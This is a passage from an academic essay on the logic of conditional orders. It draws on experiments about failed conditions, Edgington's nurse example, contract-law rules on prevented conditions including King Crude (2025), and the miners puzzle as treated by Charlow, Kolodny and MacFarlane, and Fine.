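Parsons can also derive these functions from the parts of the sentence. He represents each function as a set of pairs of possible worlds (w, w′), where w′ would be acceptable if w were the actual world. "The weather is fine" corresponds to all the pairs in which the weather is fine in w, and "attack" corresponds to all those in which the troops attack in w′. He treats "if" as the material conditional, so "attack if the weather is fine" corresponds to the pairs in which either the weather is not fine in w or the troops attack in w′. "Unless" means "or", so "attack unless the weather is fine" corresponds to the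 pairs in which either the weather is fine in w or the troops attack in w′.

The same method shows why "let the weather not be fine if you do not attack" is a different order. It corresponds to the pairs in which either the troops attack in w or the weather is not fine in w′, which swaps the worlds in which the weather and the attack are evaluated.

Vranas's pairs can handle these sentences too. For example, he defines "if and only if" by joining two conditional orders, which gives the right outcomes. But his pairs sometimes don't show which part of an order is the condition and which is the requirement. "Close the window if and only if it rains" is satisfied by rain with a closed window and by dry weather with an open one, and violated otherwise. "Let it rain if and only if you close the window" is satisfied and violated in the same cases, so Vranas's definitions make the two a single order,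 though hardly anyone would give the second. This is awkward for him, since he objected to Dummett that the two-valued reading could not distinguish two orders that differed in this way. Parsons's functions do distinguish the two window orders, because the first takes the weather as input and gives a requirement about the window as output, while the second takes the window as input and gives a requirement about the weather.

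The functions leave open what to record on a dry day. We could record the order as satisfied whenever what happened was acceptable in the circumstances. Anything that happens on a dry day is acceptable, so this agrees with the two-valued reading. Or we could first check whether the order ruled anything out in the circumstances, and record it as untriggered if it did not. Parsons's theory lets us do either and does not favour one over the other.

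### How people judge conditionals whose condition fails

Much of this debate relies on judgements about what sounds natural to say. Psychologists have tested some of these judgements, but for bets and statements, not orders. Politzer, Over and Baratgin (2010), in *Betting on conditionals*, recruited 178 French speakers in a public library and showed them a drawing of seven chips: four square (three black, one white) and three round (two black, one white). Some participants considered the sentence "if the chip is square then it is black", about a chip chosen at random. Others read that Mary had bet Peter one euro, at even money, that if the chip was square then it was black.

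The experimenters first asked for either the chance that the sentence was true or the chance that Mary would win the bet. Three of the four square chips are black, so anyone who ignores the round chips will answer 3/4. Anyone who reads the sentence as a material conditional will answer 6/7, since only the white square makes it false. For the sentence, 69% of participants gave answers based on 3/4, and 61% did for the bet. Only 2% gave answers based on 6/7 in either case.

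They then asked participants to suppose that the chip was round. Some groups could choose a third answer, either that the sentence was neither true nor false or that the bet was off. 79% chose it for the bet, both for a black round chip and for a white one, and 52% did so for the sentence.

In other groups, which had only two answers to choose from, 40% said that Mary lost in both cases and 13% that she won, while 27% ignored the instructions and wrote in that she did neither. For the sentence, 47% answered "false", 37% "true", and 13% wrote in "neither". These results count against the material conditional, under which the sentence is true and Mary wins whenever the chip is round. Politzer and colleagues suggest that participants saw a called-off bet as a kind of loss because Mary stood to gain about 29 cents on average (3/7 of a euro minus 1/7), and a round chip took that opportunity away.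 This doesn't explain why "false" was also the most common answer about the sentence, where no money was at stake.

A second run with 234 psychology undergraduates showed the same trends. Nakamura, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, repeated the experiment with 175 Chinese and 197 Japanese students. They had expected cultural differences and found some in the probability estimates. But when a third answer was available for round chips, the three countries did not differ significantly.

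| Answer for both round chips, with three options | France | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence: neither true nor false | 52% | 63% | 54% |
| Sentence: true | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Sentence: false | 28% | 13% | 19% |
| Bet: called off | 79% | 80% | 75% |
| Bet: won | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| Bet: lost | 10% | 0% | 13% |

The remaining participants gave different answers for the black chip and the white one. In all three countries, participants chose the third answer more often for bets than for statements. Nakamura and colleagues observe that "the bet is called off" is a more familiar phrase than "neither true nor false", so this difference may have as much to do with gambling as with the word "if".

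Generalising from chips also requires care. Douven, Elqayam and colleagues report in *Conditionals and Inferential Connections* that whether people call a conditional true, false or neither depends strongly on how closely its two parts are connected. A chip's shape is related to its colour only through the proportions in the drawing, whereas rain is the whole reason for closing the window.

Some experiments on conditional promises ask what the promiser must or may do if the condition fails, rather than whether the promise was kept, so they are less relevant here than they may seem. An experimenter could easily test orders directly by describing the householder's order and a dry day, then asking whether the order was carried out, disobeyed or neither. If people treat orders as they treated Mary's bet, most will choose "neither" when they can. But a form with boxes only for "done" and "not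 done" would get many "not done" ticks for dry days.

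## Making the condition false on purpose

On a dry day the order about the window is untriggered, and nobody in the house caused that. Dorothy Edgington, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on conditionals, gives an example in which the agent deliberately makes the condition false. A doctor in an emergency ward tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing." The nurse then smothers the patient with a pillow.

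Edgington uses this example to argue against the two-valued reading. If the doctor ordered the nurse to make a material conditional true, the nurse had to ensure that either he changed the dressing or the patient was not alive in the morning. The patient was not alive in the morning, so the nurse can claim to have carried out the order, which is absurd.

### Satisfied, not violated, permitted

The absurdity could lie in any of three claims: that the nurse satisfied the order, that he did not violate it, or that the order permitted him to kill the patient. These claims are easy to confuse, but the readings of the order differ in which ones they imply.

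| Reading of the order | Did the nurse satisfy it? | Did he violate it? | Did it permit the killing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued | Yes | No | Does not follow |
| Three-valued | No | No | Does not follow |

Both readings imply that he did not violate the order. It is hard to see how he could have, since a violation requires a living patient with an old dressing, and there was no living patient. This conclusion sounds too kind to him, but it doesn't excuse what he did, which was far worse than violating an order about a dressing.

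Neither reading implies that the order permitted the killing. "Change the dressing" doesn't rule out stealing the patient's watch, but it isn't permission to steal. Other orders, laws and duties may still forbid what an order doesn't rule out. "The nurse satisfied the order" would imply "the order permitted what he did" only if a speaker authorised every way of satisfying an order, and that is false even of simple orders.

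The "or" in Edgington's paraphrase makes the added premise tempting. A host who says "have tea or coffee" normally lets the guest choose, so "either let the patient be dead or change the dressing" sounds like it offers two options. A two-valued theorist can answer that the doctor never said "or", and that the same outcomes can satisfy both sentences without the sentences making the same offer. That seems a fair reply to the claim about permission, but it doesn't address the claim about satisfaction.

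In *Making Conditional Speech Acts in the Material Way*, Silva (2023) argues that the material conditional can handle orders, promises and bets. As he states the objection, this view has the absurd result that the nurse was "following the doctor's orders". Following an order suggests acting because of it, which is more than satisfying it. The two-valued theorist might therefore say that the nurse satisfied the order without obeying it, just as someone can satisfy the order "Get out!" by leaving the room without having heard it.

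The distinction between obeying an order and satisfying it works if the nurse killed the patient for an inheritance and never thought about the dressing. But suppose he killed her because he hates changing dressings and wanted to avoid changing hers. He then intentionally brought about an outcome that satisfies the order on the two-valued reading, so he has obeyed the order as well as satisfied it. The distinction therefore doesn't help in the case where it is most needed.

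### Can unspoken limits save the two-valued reading?

Edgington considers another reply that the two-valued theorist could give, which is that every order comes with an unspoken understanding about which ways of carrying it out are reasonable. A nurse who changes the dressing so clumsily that he almost strangles the patient has obeyed the doctor, though not in the way she intended. Perhaps a nurse who kills the patient also carries out the order, but in a totally unreasonable way.

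Edgington accepts the description of the clumsy nurse but thinks applying it to the killer stretches the idea too far. To show that this doesn't depend on the violence of the example, she gives a milder one. Fred asks his Head of Department to arrange for him to give the Kant lectures if he gets an extension to his appointment. The Head agrees, then does everything she can to prevent the extension. It is implausible that she is doing what Fred asked, even in an unintended way.

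The milder example is better evidence because opposing an extension is routine and legal, whereas in the ward example, horror at the killing may affect what people are willing to say about the order. It also shows that motive matters. The head of department makes the condition false whether she opposes the extension because Fred's teaching is poor or so that somebody else can have the lectures. Fred might be bitterly disappointed in the first case, but he could accuse her of going back on their agreement about Kant only in the second.

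Another repair draws on the philosopher Frank Jackson's view that someone who states a conditional also signals that they would stand by it on learning that its condition is true. Edgington extends this to orders. The doctor would then be ordering the nurse to make the material conditional true, while indicating that she would still order this if she knew the patient would live. Edgington objects that the nurse has still carried out an order, and that it is unclear why he should care what the doctor would order in a situation he has made sure will not arise.

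The remaining repair replaces the material conditional with a stronger one. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, "if A, B" is true when, of all the possible worlds where A is true, B is true in the one that differs least from the actual world. Edgington objects to it much as Parsons does with his sleeping soldier, since anyone who would ignore "if it rains, take your umbrella" in the rain would disobey it even on dry days. The theory also does badly in the ward, where the killing makes no difference to its verdict. A diligent nurse who would have changed the dressing if the patient had lived satisfies the order even if he kills her, and a lazy nurse who kills her violates it.

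Edgington's own view is close to Dummett's picture of the sealed envelope. If the patient is dead in the morning, the doctor's words don't have the force of an order to change the dressing, and the nurse can't claim credit for carrying one out. The three-valued reading also gives this welcome result. But neither view explains what was wrong with killing the patient, since both treat the order the same way if the patient dies of her injuries overnight. Parsons's functions have the same gap, because they don't specify which circumstances the agent may bring about.

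### What the speaker wants of the condition

The words of a conditional order usually leave out what determines whether the agent may prevent the condition. Edgington's example about desires helps show what is missing. Someone has entered a competition with a very small chance of winning, and wants a friend to tell Fred straight away if she wins. She prefers winning with Fred told to winning with Fred not told. That doesn't mean she would be content for the conditional to come true in any way, because the most likely way is for her to lose, and she wants to win.

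Conditional orders work similarly. Someone who sincerely says "if A, do B" normally prefers A with B to A without B. That preference doesn't determine how she ranks either outcome against not having A, and this ranking varies from order to order.

Some orders leave the agent free to make the condition false. A father who says "if you drink, don't drive" is just as happy, and probably happier, if his daughter drinks nothing. He has no complaint even if she stays sober just so that she can drive home. Many everyday regulations have this form. An order to register a dog if you keep one leaves you free not to keep a dog, even if your only reason is to avoid the paperwork.

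Other conditions are signs that the person following the order shouldn't tamper with. "If the alarm sounds, leave the building" uses the alarm as a sign of fire. The person who gave the order hopes the alarm won't sound, but she wants it to sound if there is a fire, and only then. She would object if someone took out the battery, but she would thank someone who blew out a candle before it set fire to the curtains, even though both actions prevent the alarm from sounding. She objects to tampering with the connection between the alarm and fire, and a ranking of "alarm" against "no alarm" cannot express that objection.

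A speaker may also want the condition to hold. A restaurant owner who tells a waiter "if a customer calls, take the order" hopes for calls. If the waiter unplugs the telephone, he will never have to take an order, but he has defeated the purpose of having him there. If nobody happens to call one evening, the owner may be just as disappointed with the takings, but she has no complaint about the waiter.

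| Order | Speaker's attitude to the condition | A harmless way for it to fail | An objectionable way |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you drink, don't drive" | Free to avoid | Staying sober | None that concerns this order |
| "If the alarm sounds, leave" | To be left alone | Preventing the fire | Removing the battery |
| "If a customer calls, take the order" | Wanted to hold | Nobody wants a meal | Unplugging the telephone |

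The doctor's order belongs with the restaurant owner's, since the point of the ward is to keep the patient alive. But slight changes can move an order from one row to another. If the doctor says "if the patient is still in pain at noon, give her a second dose", she hopes the condition will be false, and the nurse may help make it false by making the patient more comfortable, but not by killing her. So a speaker may hope that a condition will be false without welcoming every way of making it false.

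The sorting also affects the argument between the two readings. Dummett's child, who stays indoors because she cannot find her coat, seems to have complied with her mother's order. The nurse, who also prevented the condition, seems not to have complied with the doctor's. If these judgements were about the logic of "if", they would conflict, since the two orders have the same form. They are consistent if people say "complied" when the speaker would accept how the agent made the condition false. In that case, Dummett's example supports the two-valued reading less than it appears to, and Edgington's example counts less against it.

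Each view still has to explain a judgment that seems to count against it. The two-valued theorist has to say that the nurse satisfied the order and then explain why saying so sounds so wrong. The three-valued theorist has the easier task of explaining why it sounds right to say that the child complied, and can do so by pointing out that she took care not to violate the order.

### Conditions that fail by themselves

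The entry in the record is the same whether the patient dies of her injuries or is smothered with the pillow. Kenny drew a distinction that separates the two cases. On his account, you don't satisfy an order to *make* a conditional true when its condition fails "through no fault of yours", as with the marriage proposal that never came.

Kenny's distinction separates the right cases, but treating the order as an order to make a conditional true gives a nurse who kills his patient a better record than one whose patient dies despite good care. The nurse who smothers his patient makes the conditional true by making its condition false, so he satisfies the order. The nurse whose patient dies of her injuries has not made the conditional true, so he does not satisfy it. The two-valued theorist can avoid this result by going back to "let it be the case", but then both nurses satisfy the order and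 the distinction is lost.

Vranas can account for it without this reversal. His ordinary notions of satisfaction, violation and avoidance don't depend on who brought the outcome about, but he notes that each can also have a personal version. In this personal sense, someone satisfies an order if she makes its satisfaction proposition true, and avoids it if she makes its condition false. On a dry day the window order is avoided without anyone avoiding it, whereas the nurse did avoid the doctor's order. The three-valued theorist can therefore say both that the doctor's order was untriggered and that the nurse caused this.

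Recording that someone avoided an order still doesn't settle whether they deserve blame. The daughter who stays sober has also avoided her father's order, and she deserves praise for it. Making a condition fail doesn't always involve fault, to use Kenny's word. A nurse may give a patient the prescribed drug and trigger a fatal allergy that nobody knew about. He made the condition fail but did nothing wrong. Another nurse may hear the patient choking and go on reading his newspaper. He is clearly at fault, even though some would say that he merely let the condition fail.

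To judge the agent, we therefore need to know whether he made the condition fail, whether the speaker objected to its failing in that way, and sometimes why he did it. Contract lawyers have had to turn these questions into rules because contracts often make one party pay if something happens, which gives that party a reason to prevent it.

### Contract law when a party blocks a condition

In law, a condition precedent is an event that must happen before a duty takes effect. Under section 162 of the *German Civil Code* (2002), if the party who would lose by the condition prevents it in bad faith, the condition counts as satisfied. The section also treats a condition as unsatisfied if the party who would gain by it brings it about in bad faith.

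Article 1304-3 of the French Civil Code contains a similar pair of rules. A condition on which a duty depends counts as fulfilled if a party with an interest in its failure prevented it. A condition that would end a duty counts as having failed if the party with an interest in its fulfillment brought it about. Both rules are based on the party's interest, which is usually easier to prove than a state of mind, and neither mentions bad faith.

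In the United States, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is an influential summary of the law that courts may follow but need not. Under section 245, if a party breaches a contract by failing to perform, and the breach contributes materially to the non-occurrence of a condition of one of that party's own duties, the non-occurrence is excused. The duty can then fall due even though the condition has not occurred. Excusing a condition differs slightly from treating it as having occurred, but the result may be the same for the party who has to pay.

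English law has taken longer to settle. *King Crude Carriers SA v Ridgebury November LLC* (Hamblen and Burrows, 2025), a UK Supreme Court judgment, traces the uncertainty to *Mackay v Dick*, a Scottish appeal that the House of Lords decided in 1881. A railway builder had agreed to buy a steam-powered digging machine, subject to a test of whether it could dig at least 350 cubic yards of clay in a day at a particular railway cutting belonging to him. If it passed, he would keep it and pay, and if it failed, the seller would take it away. The buyer never provided a properly prepared face for it to dig, so there was no proper trial. The House of Lords held that he had to pay.

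Two of the judges reached this result for different reasons. Lord Watson thought that the price was due only if the machine passed the test. But because the buyer's own fault had thwarted the test, he reasoned, the sellers "must be taken to have fulfilled the condition". He took this rule from Scots law, which had borrowed it from the civil law, the tradition that includes the German and French codes.

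Lord Blackburn reasoned that when two parties agree on something that needs both of them, each promises to do whatever is necessary on their own part. He also reversed the condition. In his view, the buyer had agreed to keep the machine and pay for it *unless* it failed a fair test. It had not failed one, and because of the buyer's own default it never would, so the buyer owed the price without any need to pretend that the machine had passed. The outcome when no test takes place thus depends on whether passing triggers the duty to pay or failing removes it, and a contract may leave this unclear.

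### The undelivered deposits

English judges disagreed for more than a century about whether Lord Watson's rule was also part of English law. The question finally mattered in *King Crude*. In April 2020 three companies agreed to buy three ships. Each buyer had to lodge a deposit of 10% of the price within three banking days after the firm holding the deposit confirmed that the account was open. The buyers, in breach of contract, never supplied the documents needed to open the accounts. The firm therefore never opened the accounts or sent the confirmations, and on the wording of the contracts no deposit fell due.

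The sellers cancelled the contracts and claimed the deposits, which totalled US$4.94 million. They needed to claim them as debts, because a creditor who claims a debt does not have to show any loss. For the purposes of the dispute, the courts assumed that the ships had risen in value, so the sellers had apparently lost nothing and could expect only nominal damages. Arbitrators found for the sellers, the Commercial Court for the buyers, and the Court of Appeal for the sellers.

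In November 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously found for the buyers. Hamblen and Burrows held that no principle of English law treats a condition as fulfilled because the debtor wrongfully prevented it. Their ruling did not change the position in Scotland. Their reasoning drew partly on the earlier cases, which point in different directions. In several that seemed to support Lord Watson, damages might have come to the same sum as the debt. In a 1787 case, for example, shipowners could claim for unused cargo space only with a certificate from the charterers' agents, who failed to provide it. The court treated the owners' efforts to get the certificate as "equal to performance", but the charterers had broken the contract and would have owed damages anyway.

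They also objected on principle that fictions make legal reasoning harder to follow, and that this one would have strange effects if courts applied it generally. In *Colley v Overseas Exporters* (1921), the buyer of some leather belting failed to name an effective ship, so the seller could not load the goods and ownership never passed. The judge awarded damages but refused to award the price, because that would have made the buyer pay for goods that still belonged to the seller. The Supreme Court preferred to ask what the parties had expressly or impliedly agreed, and to leave the injured party to claim damages for any breach.

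The sellers also argued that the contracts contained an unstated term under which the requirement to open the accounts no longer applied if the buyers wrongfully prevented it. The court refused to imply one. The contracts worked without it, it was not obvious that the parties had intended it, and it was hard to reconcile with a clause that let the sellers cancel and claim compensation if no deposit was lodged. The parties agreed that the buyers had a duty to supply the documents and disagreed only about the consequences of breaking it.

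Preventing a condition from being met may not even be a breach of contract. In *Thompson v ASDA-MFI Group*, decided in 1988, a man held options that lapsed if he no longer worked for a company in the group. The group sold the company he worked for. Scott J, the judge, thought that preventing the condition would be a breach only if the contract contained an implied promise not to prevent it. Otherwise, the condition would fail and the options would lapse, as the contract provided.

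| Rule | What the party who blocked the condition must have done | What happens to the condition |
|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code, section 162 | Prevented it in bad faith, to avoid a disadvantage | It counts as satisfied |
| French Civil Code, article 1304-3 | Prevented it, with an interest in its failure | It counts as fulfilled |
| US Restatement, section 245 | Broken the contract in a way that contributed materially to its failure | The duty can fall due without it |
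| English law after *King Crude* | Broken an express or implied term | It remains unfulfilled, and the other party can claim damages |

### Which rule suits orders

If we treated the nurse as a German court treats a debtor who acts in bad faith, the patient would count as alive in the morning, and the nurse would have violated the order because nobody changed the dressing. But killing the patient would then be the same violation as forgetting the dressing. Worse, a nurse who smothered the patient and then changed the dressing on the body would have satisfied the order.

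The problem with treating the condition as fulfilled is that the required act usually has a point only if the condition holds. Fresh dressings are no use to a dead patient, and a waiter can't take the order of a customer who never got through. Debts are different because one party can pay whatever has happened, and the other generally wants the money just as much. The approach therefore suits orders that resemble debts. Suppose an office manager tells a clerk, "If the plumber's invoice arrives by Friday, pay it", and the clerk tells the plumber to send it to an address that doesn't exist. The manager will still want the plumber paid, so it is sensible to act as if the invoice had arrived.

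A duty not to interfere suits a much wider range of orders. The doctor's order comes with an unstated instruction not to bring about the patient's death. By killing the patient, the nurse leaves the order about the dressing untriggered but violates the unstated instruction, along with the law against murder. This explains what the nurse did wrong without claiming that the patient lived or that the nurse did what the doctor asked. The duty also explains Fred's complaint against a Head of Department who schemes to keep him from the Kant lectures, although no law forbids it.

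How much the unstated instruction requires depends on what the speaker wants to happen with the condition. A father who says "if you drink, don't drive" is not also telling anyone to drink. The order about the alarm includes an unstated instruction not to tamper with it, and in a badly run building that instruction may be more important than the order itself. Where the speaker wants the condition to hold, something like Lord Blackburn's duty seems right, and the agent must do their part. The waiter must leave the telephone plugged in and probably put the receiver back if he knocks it off, but he doesn't have to walk the streets looking for customers.

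Section 162's rule about bringing a condition about has a counterpart here. An office worker who wants to go home early can set off the alarm and then obey the order to leave when it sounds. He has satisfied the order on every reading, since the alarm sounded and he left. If the order comes with an instruction to leave the alarm alone, he has violated that instruction, and the manager can say so while accepting that he left when the alarm sounded.

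A two-valued theorist can accept all of this. She can say that the nurse satisfied the order about the dressing but violated the unstated instruction not to interfere, and she will list the same wrongs as anyone else. She differs from the three-valued theorist only in crediting him with satisfying the order. Edgington's objection to tacit limits still counts against giving him that credit, but it does not apply to the unstated instruction, which is separate from the original order and does not limit how to carry it out.

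English courts are slow to imply terms into commercial contracts because the parties could have written them down, often with lawyers to help. A doctor on a night shift says one sentence and leaves nearly everything else to the nurse's good sense, so a hearer should be more willing than a judge to supply what the speaker left out. A useful test is to imagine the agent first asking permission to make the condition false. If the child asks, "May I stay in instead?", her mother will probably say yes. If the waiter asks whether he may unplug the telephone, he already knows the answer is no.

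## What the agent knows about the condition

A householder tells her lodger, "If it rains, close the window." That afternoon it rains for an hour while he is in the cellar, where he can't see or hear it, and the window stays open. On every reading discussed so far, he has violated the order, because it rained and he didn't close the window. He may protest that the order never applied, since as far as he could tell it hadn't rained.

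His protest raises the question of what triggers the order. A fact-triggered order applies whenever its condition holds, even if the agent doesn't know it. An information-triggered order applies when the agent's information indicates that the condition holds. Fine calls these orders "objective" and "subjective" respectively. He points out that the two coincide if the agent always knows the relevant circumstances, and that they should coincide if the order is to guide anyone. Suppose someone tells the agent to thank the gods if the Continuum Hypothesis is true. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute this conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. If the agent can't find out whether it is true, the order is of little use to him.

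The wording of a conditional order sometimes settles whether the agent's knowledge matters. Parsons's "run if you see the tiger" requires nothing of someone who walks past a tiger hidden in the grass. Roberts, in *Conditional plans and imperatives*, adapts an example from Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou in which a combat instructor tells soldiers to burn away the foliage if there might be snipers in the trees. Whether there "might be" snipers depends on what the soldiers know, so the order can apply even when the trees are empty. "If it rains" has no word like "see" or "might", and people who use it seldom think about what should happen if nobody notices the rain.

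### An umbrella, sunglasses or both

Charlow's packing advice, which counted against the wide-scope form, is for the traveller to take only the umbrella if it rains and only the sunglasses if it doesn't. The advice is also to take both, since nobody knows whether it will rain.

Let R stand for rain, U for bringing the umbrella and S for bringing the sunglasses. On the two-valued reading, the instructions are !(R → (U ∧ ¬S)), !(¬R → (S ∧ ¬U)) and !(U ∧ S). The table lists the instructions she violates in each of the eight possible outcomes.

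| She brings | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only | Third | Second and third |
| Sunglasses only | First and third | Third |
| Both | First | Second |
| Neither | First and third | Second and third |

No cell is empty, so anyone who gives this advice should sound as confused as someone who says "close the window and leave it open". But a traveller who brings both has followed the advice, and nobody would criticise her afterwards for carrying sunglasses in the rain.

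One repair is to read "if it rains" in the conditional instructions as short for "if it rains and you know it". The traveller doesn't know, so neither conditional instruction applies, and she can satisfy the third instruction. Charlow flatly denies that the instructions mean this, because, heard naturally, they don't refer to anyone's knowledge.

A small addition to the story supports him. Suppose the adviser learns that it is pouring at the traveller's destination, but she hasn't heard. He will immediately conclude that she should take the umbrella and leave the sunglasses, and he will hurry to tell her. If the instruction applied only once she knew about the rain, he could not yet draw that conclusion.

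### Ten miners in two shafts

The choice matters much more in a case that Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take from Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan. Flood water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers don't know which, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking one shaft sends all the water into the other.

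| The rescuers | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | All ten live | All ten die |
| Block B | All ten die | All ten live |
| Block neither | Nine live | Nine live |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five of them on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Rescuers who want to save the most miners on average should block A only if they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

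Charlow, in *Restricting and Embedding Imperatives*, turns the case into three orders: "if they're in A, block A", "if they're in B, block B" and "don't block either shaft". On the two-valued reading, the agent can satisfy all three only if the miners are in neither shaft, which everyone knows to be false. Yet the orders seem to be sound advice, though Charlow concedes that some people dispute this. As with the umbrella and sunglasses, the third order calls for an option that is best only for someone who doesn't know all the facts.

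Kolodny and MacFarlane defend it, and they reject both the view that what we ought to do depends on the facts and the view that it depends on the agent's information. Their arguments about "ought" sentences carry over to orders fairly directly. If people ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, known and unknown, then the rescuers ought to block the shaft that the miners are in. Rescuers who don't know which shaft that is can't use this advice. G. E. Moore thought that we could still be justified in saying we ought to do what is *probably* best given all the facts. That doesn't help here, because the rescuers know that blocking neither shaft isn't best given all the facts.

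Suppose instead that what people ought to do depends only on their own information. We must then replace "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" with "if we *know* that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the original sentence seems acceptable too. They also think that advice would make no sense on this view. An adviser who knows that the miners are in A will tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The rescuers were already right about what is best given their own information, so he can't be correcting them about that. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Judith Jarvis Thomson, who remarked that when people ask her for moral advice, she takes her job to be finding out what is the case, and not just what they believe.

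Kolodny and MacFarlane argue against giving "ought" two senses, one for the adviser and one for the rescuers. They imagine a second adviser, who doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better. He can see that blocking A will now save nine miners for certain, and that either of the other choices could drown all ten, so he too will say, "No, you ought to block shaft A." That is not the best choice given all the facts, nor the best given what the rescuers know, so his "ought" would need a third sense, and further advisers would need more.

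Kolodny and MacFarlane's solution is to give up modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A, B" and A. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true, and the miners may in fact be in A, but it doesn't follow that the rescuers ought to block A. On their account, we evaluate a conditional by adding the condition to our information and judging the rest of the sentence in light of the result. Blocking A is clearly right with "the miners are in A" added, but reckless without it. The rule is safe when the condition is already known, because adding it then changes nothing. A dialogue in Kaufmann and Kaufmann fits this account. One person says that it's hot inside, and the other replies with the instruction to open the window if it's hot inside, then concludes "so open the window". The inference sounds fine because by then they both know it's hot.

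Modus ponens is so basic a rule that giving it up is a serious step, and theorists still disagree about whether the case requires it. Charlow notes that one can define valid inference so as to keep both the rule and the packing advice. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) replaces bodies of information with a division of the possibilities that the context makes salient, but modus ponens is still invalid on its account.

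Whether or not the rule holds, the miners example helps with the question of what triggers a conditional order. The condition in "if they're in A, block A" is about where the miners are, not what anyone knows about their location. But the rescuers can't use the order to decide what to do until they find out where the miners are.

### Limiting the situations an order covers

Many linguists think an if-clause limits the cases that the rest of the sentence is about. In *What we know and what to do*, Charlow (2011) explains how "if" limits "must" and "should" by comparing it to the way "under 12" limits who "every person" covers in "every person under 12 loves their mother".

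Magdalena Schwager, who later published as Kaufmann, applied the idea to orders in 2006. On her view, "close the window" contains an unspoken element much like "must", and means roughly that you close the window in the best of the possibilities still open. "If it rains" removes the dry possibilities, so "if it rains, close the window" means that you close it in the best of the rainy ones. Schwager also limits when a speaker may properly use an imperative, to explain why an order doesn't sound like a report about what somebody must do. Her later work as Kaufmann keeps both the unspoken element and limits of this kind.

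Charlow objects that Schwager's 2006 version leaves out what is distinctive about giving an order. Among other things, it requires the speaker to know all the relevant information and preferences, so that she can't be mistaken about what the hearer must do. But then the hearer already had to do it before she spoke, whereas an order normally creates a new requirement.

The miners case raises a separate difficulty, because limiting the possibilities isn't enough if their ranking stays fixed. The miners are in either A or B. If one of the best possibilities open to the rescuers has the miners in A, it is also among the best of the possibilities with the miners in A, since removing the others can't produce a better rival. Under the first conditional order, the rescuers block A in all the best possibilities with the miners in A. By the same reasoning, if the miners are in B, the rescuers block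 B. So the rescuers block one of the shafts in every one of the best possibilities overall, which makes "don't block either shaft" bad advice.

The ranking therefore has to change with the information, and Charlow suggests why. If the miners are in A, blocking A would save all ten. That is a reason to block it for someone who knows they are there, but a rescuer who doesn't know can't treat it as one.

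For orders, Charlow builds this into a set of contingency plans, which are to-do lists like von Fintel's that vary from one contingency to another. He first treats the contingencies as possible worlds, so that "if it rains, close the window" adds closing the window to the hearer's list in the worlds where it rains. On a dry day nothing is then on the list, so the theory fails to predict that "if it rains, you must close the window" is true. But that sentence is surely true in any weather once the householder has given her order.

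In his second attempt, the contingencies are bodies of information. The order now adds closing the window to the hearer's list for every body of information that includes rain. To find out whether "if it rains, you must close the window" is true on a dry day, we add rain to what is known and check whether closing the window is on the list for the resulting body of information. In the miners case, rescuers who know that the miners are in A have one list, those who know that they are in B have another, and those who don't know where they are have a third.

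As stated, though, the rule for plain orders is too broad. Charlow treats an order without an if-clause as covering every possible addition to the present information. "Don't block either shaft" would then stay on the list even after the rescuers learned that the miners were in A, and would clash with "block A". The speaker plainly meant the order to apply only while the rescuers didn't know where the miners were. In the packing advice, the words "since we don't know" make this limit explicit, and the third order about the shafts needs a similar limit, whether stated or implied.

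Roberts shows that a theorist can limit the situations without the hidden "must" or bodies of information. She treats a conditional goal as a pair of a condition and something to achieve if that condition comes about in the actual world. An if-clause adds to the background we use to pick out the circumstances in which the hearer should act. *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics* (Roberts 2023) develops this into an account on which an order has "realization conditions" instead of truth conditions. This account suits the lodger's order better than the miners', because the householder cares whether rain comes in, and the lodger's beliefs about it matter to her only as a means to keeping the carpet dry.

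### Plans that comply with an order

For Charlow, orders put things into a plan, whereas for Fine, the plan itself complies with a conditional order or contravenes it. Fine first considers a simpler view, on which actions comply with an order, but only relative to a situation. Taking an umbrella complies with "if it rains, take an umbrella" relative to rain, and doing nothing complies with it relative to dry weather.

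He rejects this view because of orders that link what to do in one situation with what to do in another. One order is to take either an umbrella if it rains and a parasol if it is sunny, or a coat if it rains and a hat if it is sunny. A second order pairs the umbrella with the hat and the coat with the parasol. Both orders allow an umbrella or a coat if it rains and a parasol or a hat if it is sunny, so whatever the weather, any action that complies with one also complies with the other. But the orders are clearly different, because a person preparing to follow the first would put different things by the door than a person preparing to follow the second.

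Fine therefore defines a plan as a function that assigns an action to every situation. For example, a plan that includes the pairs (rain, umbrella) and (sun, parasol) complies with the first order but not the second. Where the order requires nothing, the plan can assign the "null action", which is to do nothing in particular.

This lets us assess an agent's plan even when an order is never triggered, which we couldn't do from a record of the weather and the window alone. A lodger who plans to let the rain in has the wrong plan even in a dry month, just like the person who planned to go without an umbrella in the rain. Fine suggests that an order may most immediately require a change in our "readiness to act" rather than in what we actually do. He finds this view natural for agents who can make decisions and plan ahead, but he doesn't think conditional orders require us to accept it.

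Fine makes the same point about a plain order with the example of a man who trips. The man hears "do not shut the door", runs to shut it, and trips, so the door stays open as the speaker wanted. Fine thinks it plausible that the man hasn't complied, because he tried to shut the door and failed, rather than *refraining* from shutting it. In the terms used so far, a speaker who cares only about the door can call the order satisfied, though the man didn't obey it.

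An agent can also violate an order despite having the right plan. The lodger in the cellar may have fully intended to close the window if it rained, but he didn't close it. It is therefore better to record the plan and the outcome separately than to let either replace the other. The householder can judge the outcome by checking whether the carpet is wet, but to learn the plan she has to rely on what the lodger tells her or on what he does the next time it rains.

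Fine's situations can be facts or states of information. He recommends taking the situation as the agent finds it, and he holds that what she should do depends on *all* her relevant information, much as Rudolf Carnap held that the probability we give a claim should rest on our total evidence. A plan based on all her information works well for the traveller. She takes the umbrella if she knows it will rain, the sunglasses if she knows it won't, and both if she doesn't know, so the three instructions no longer conflict.

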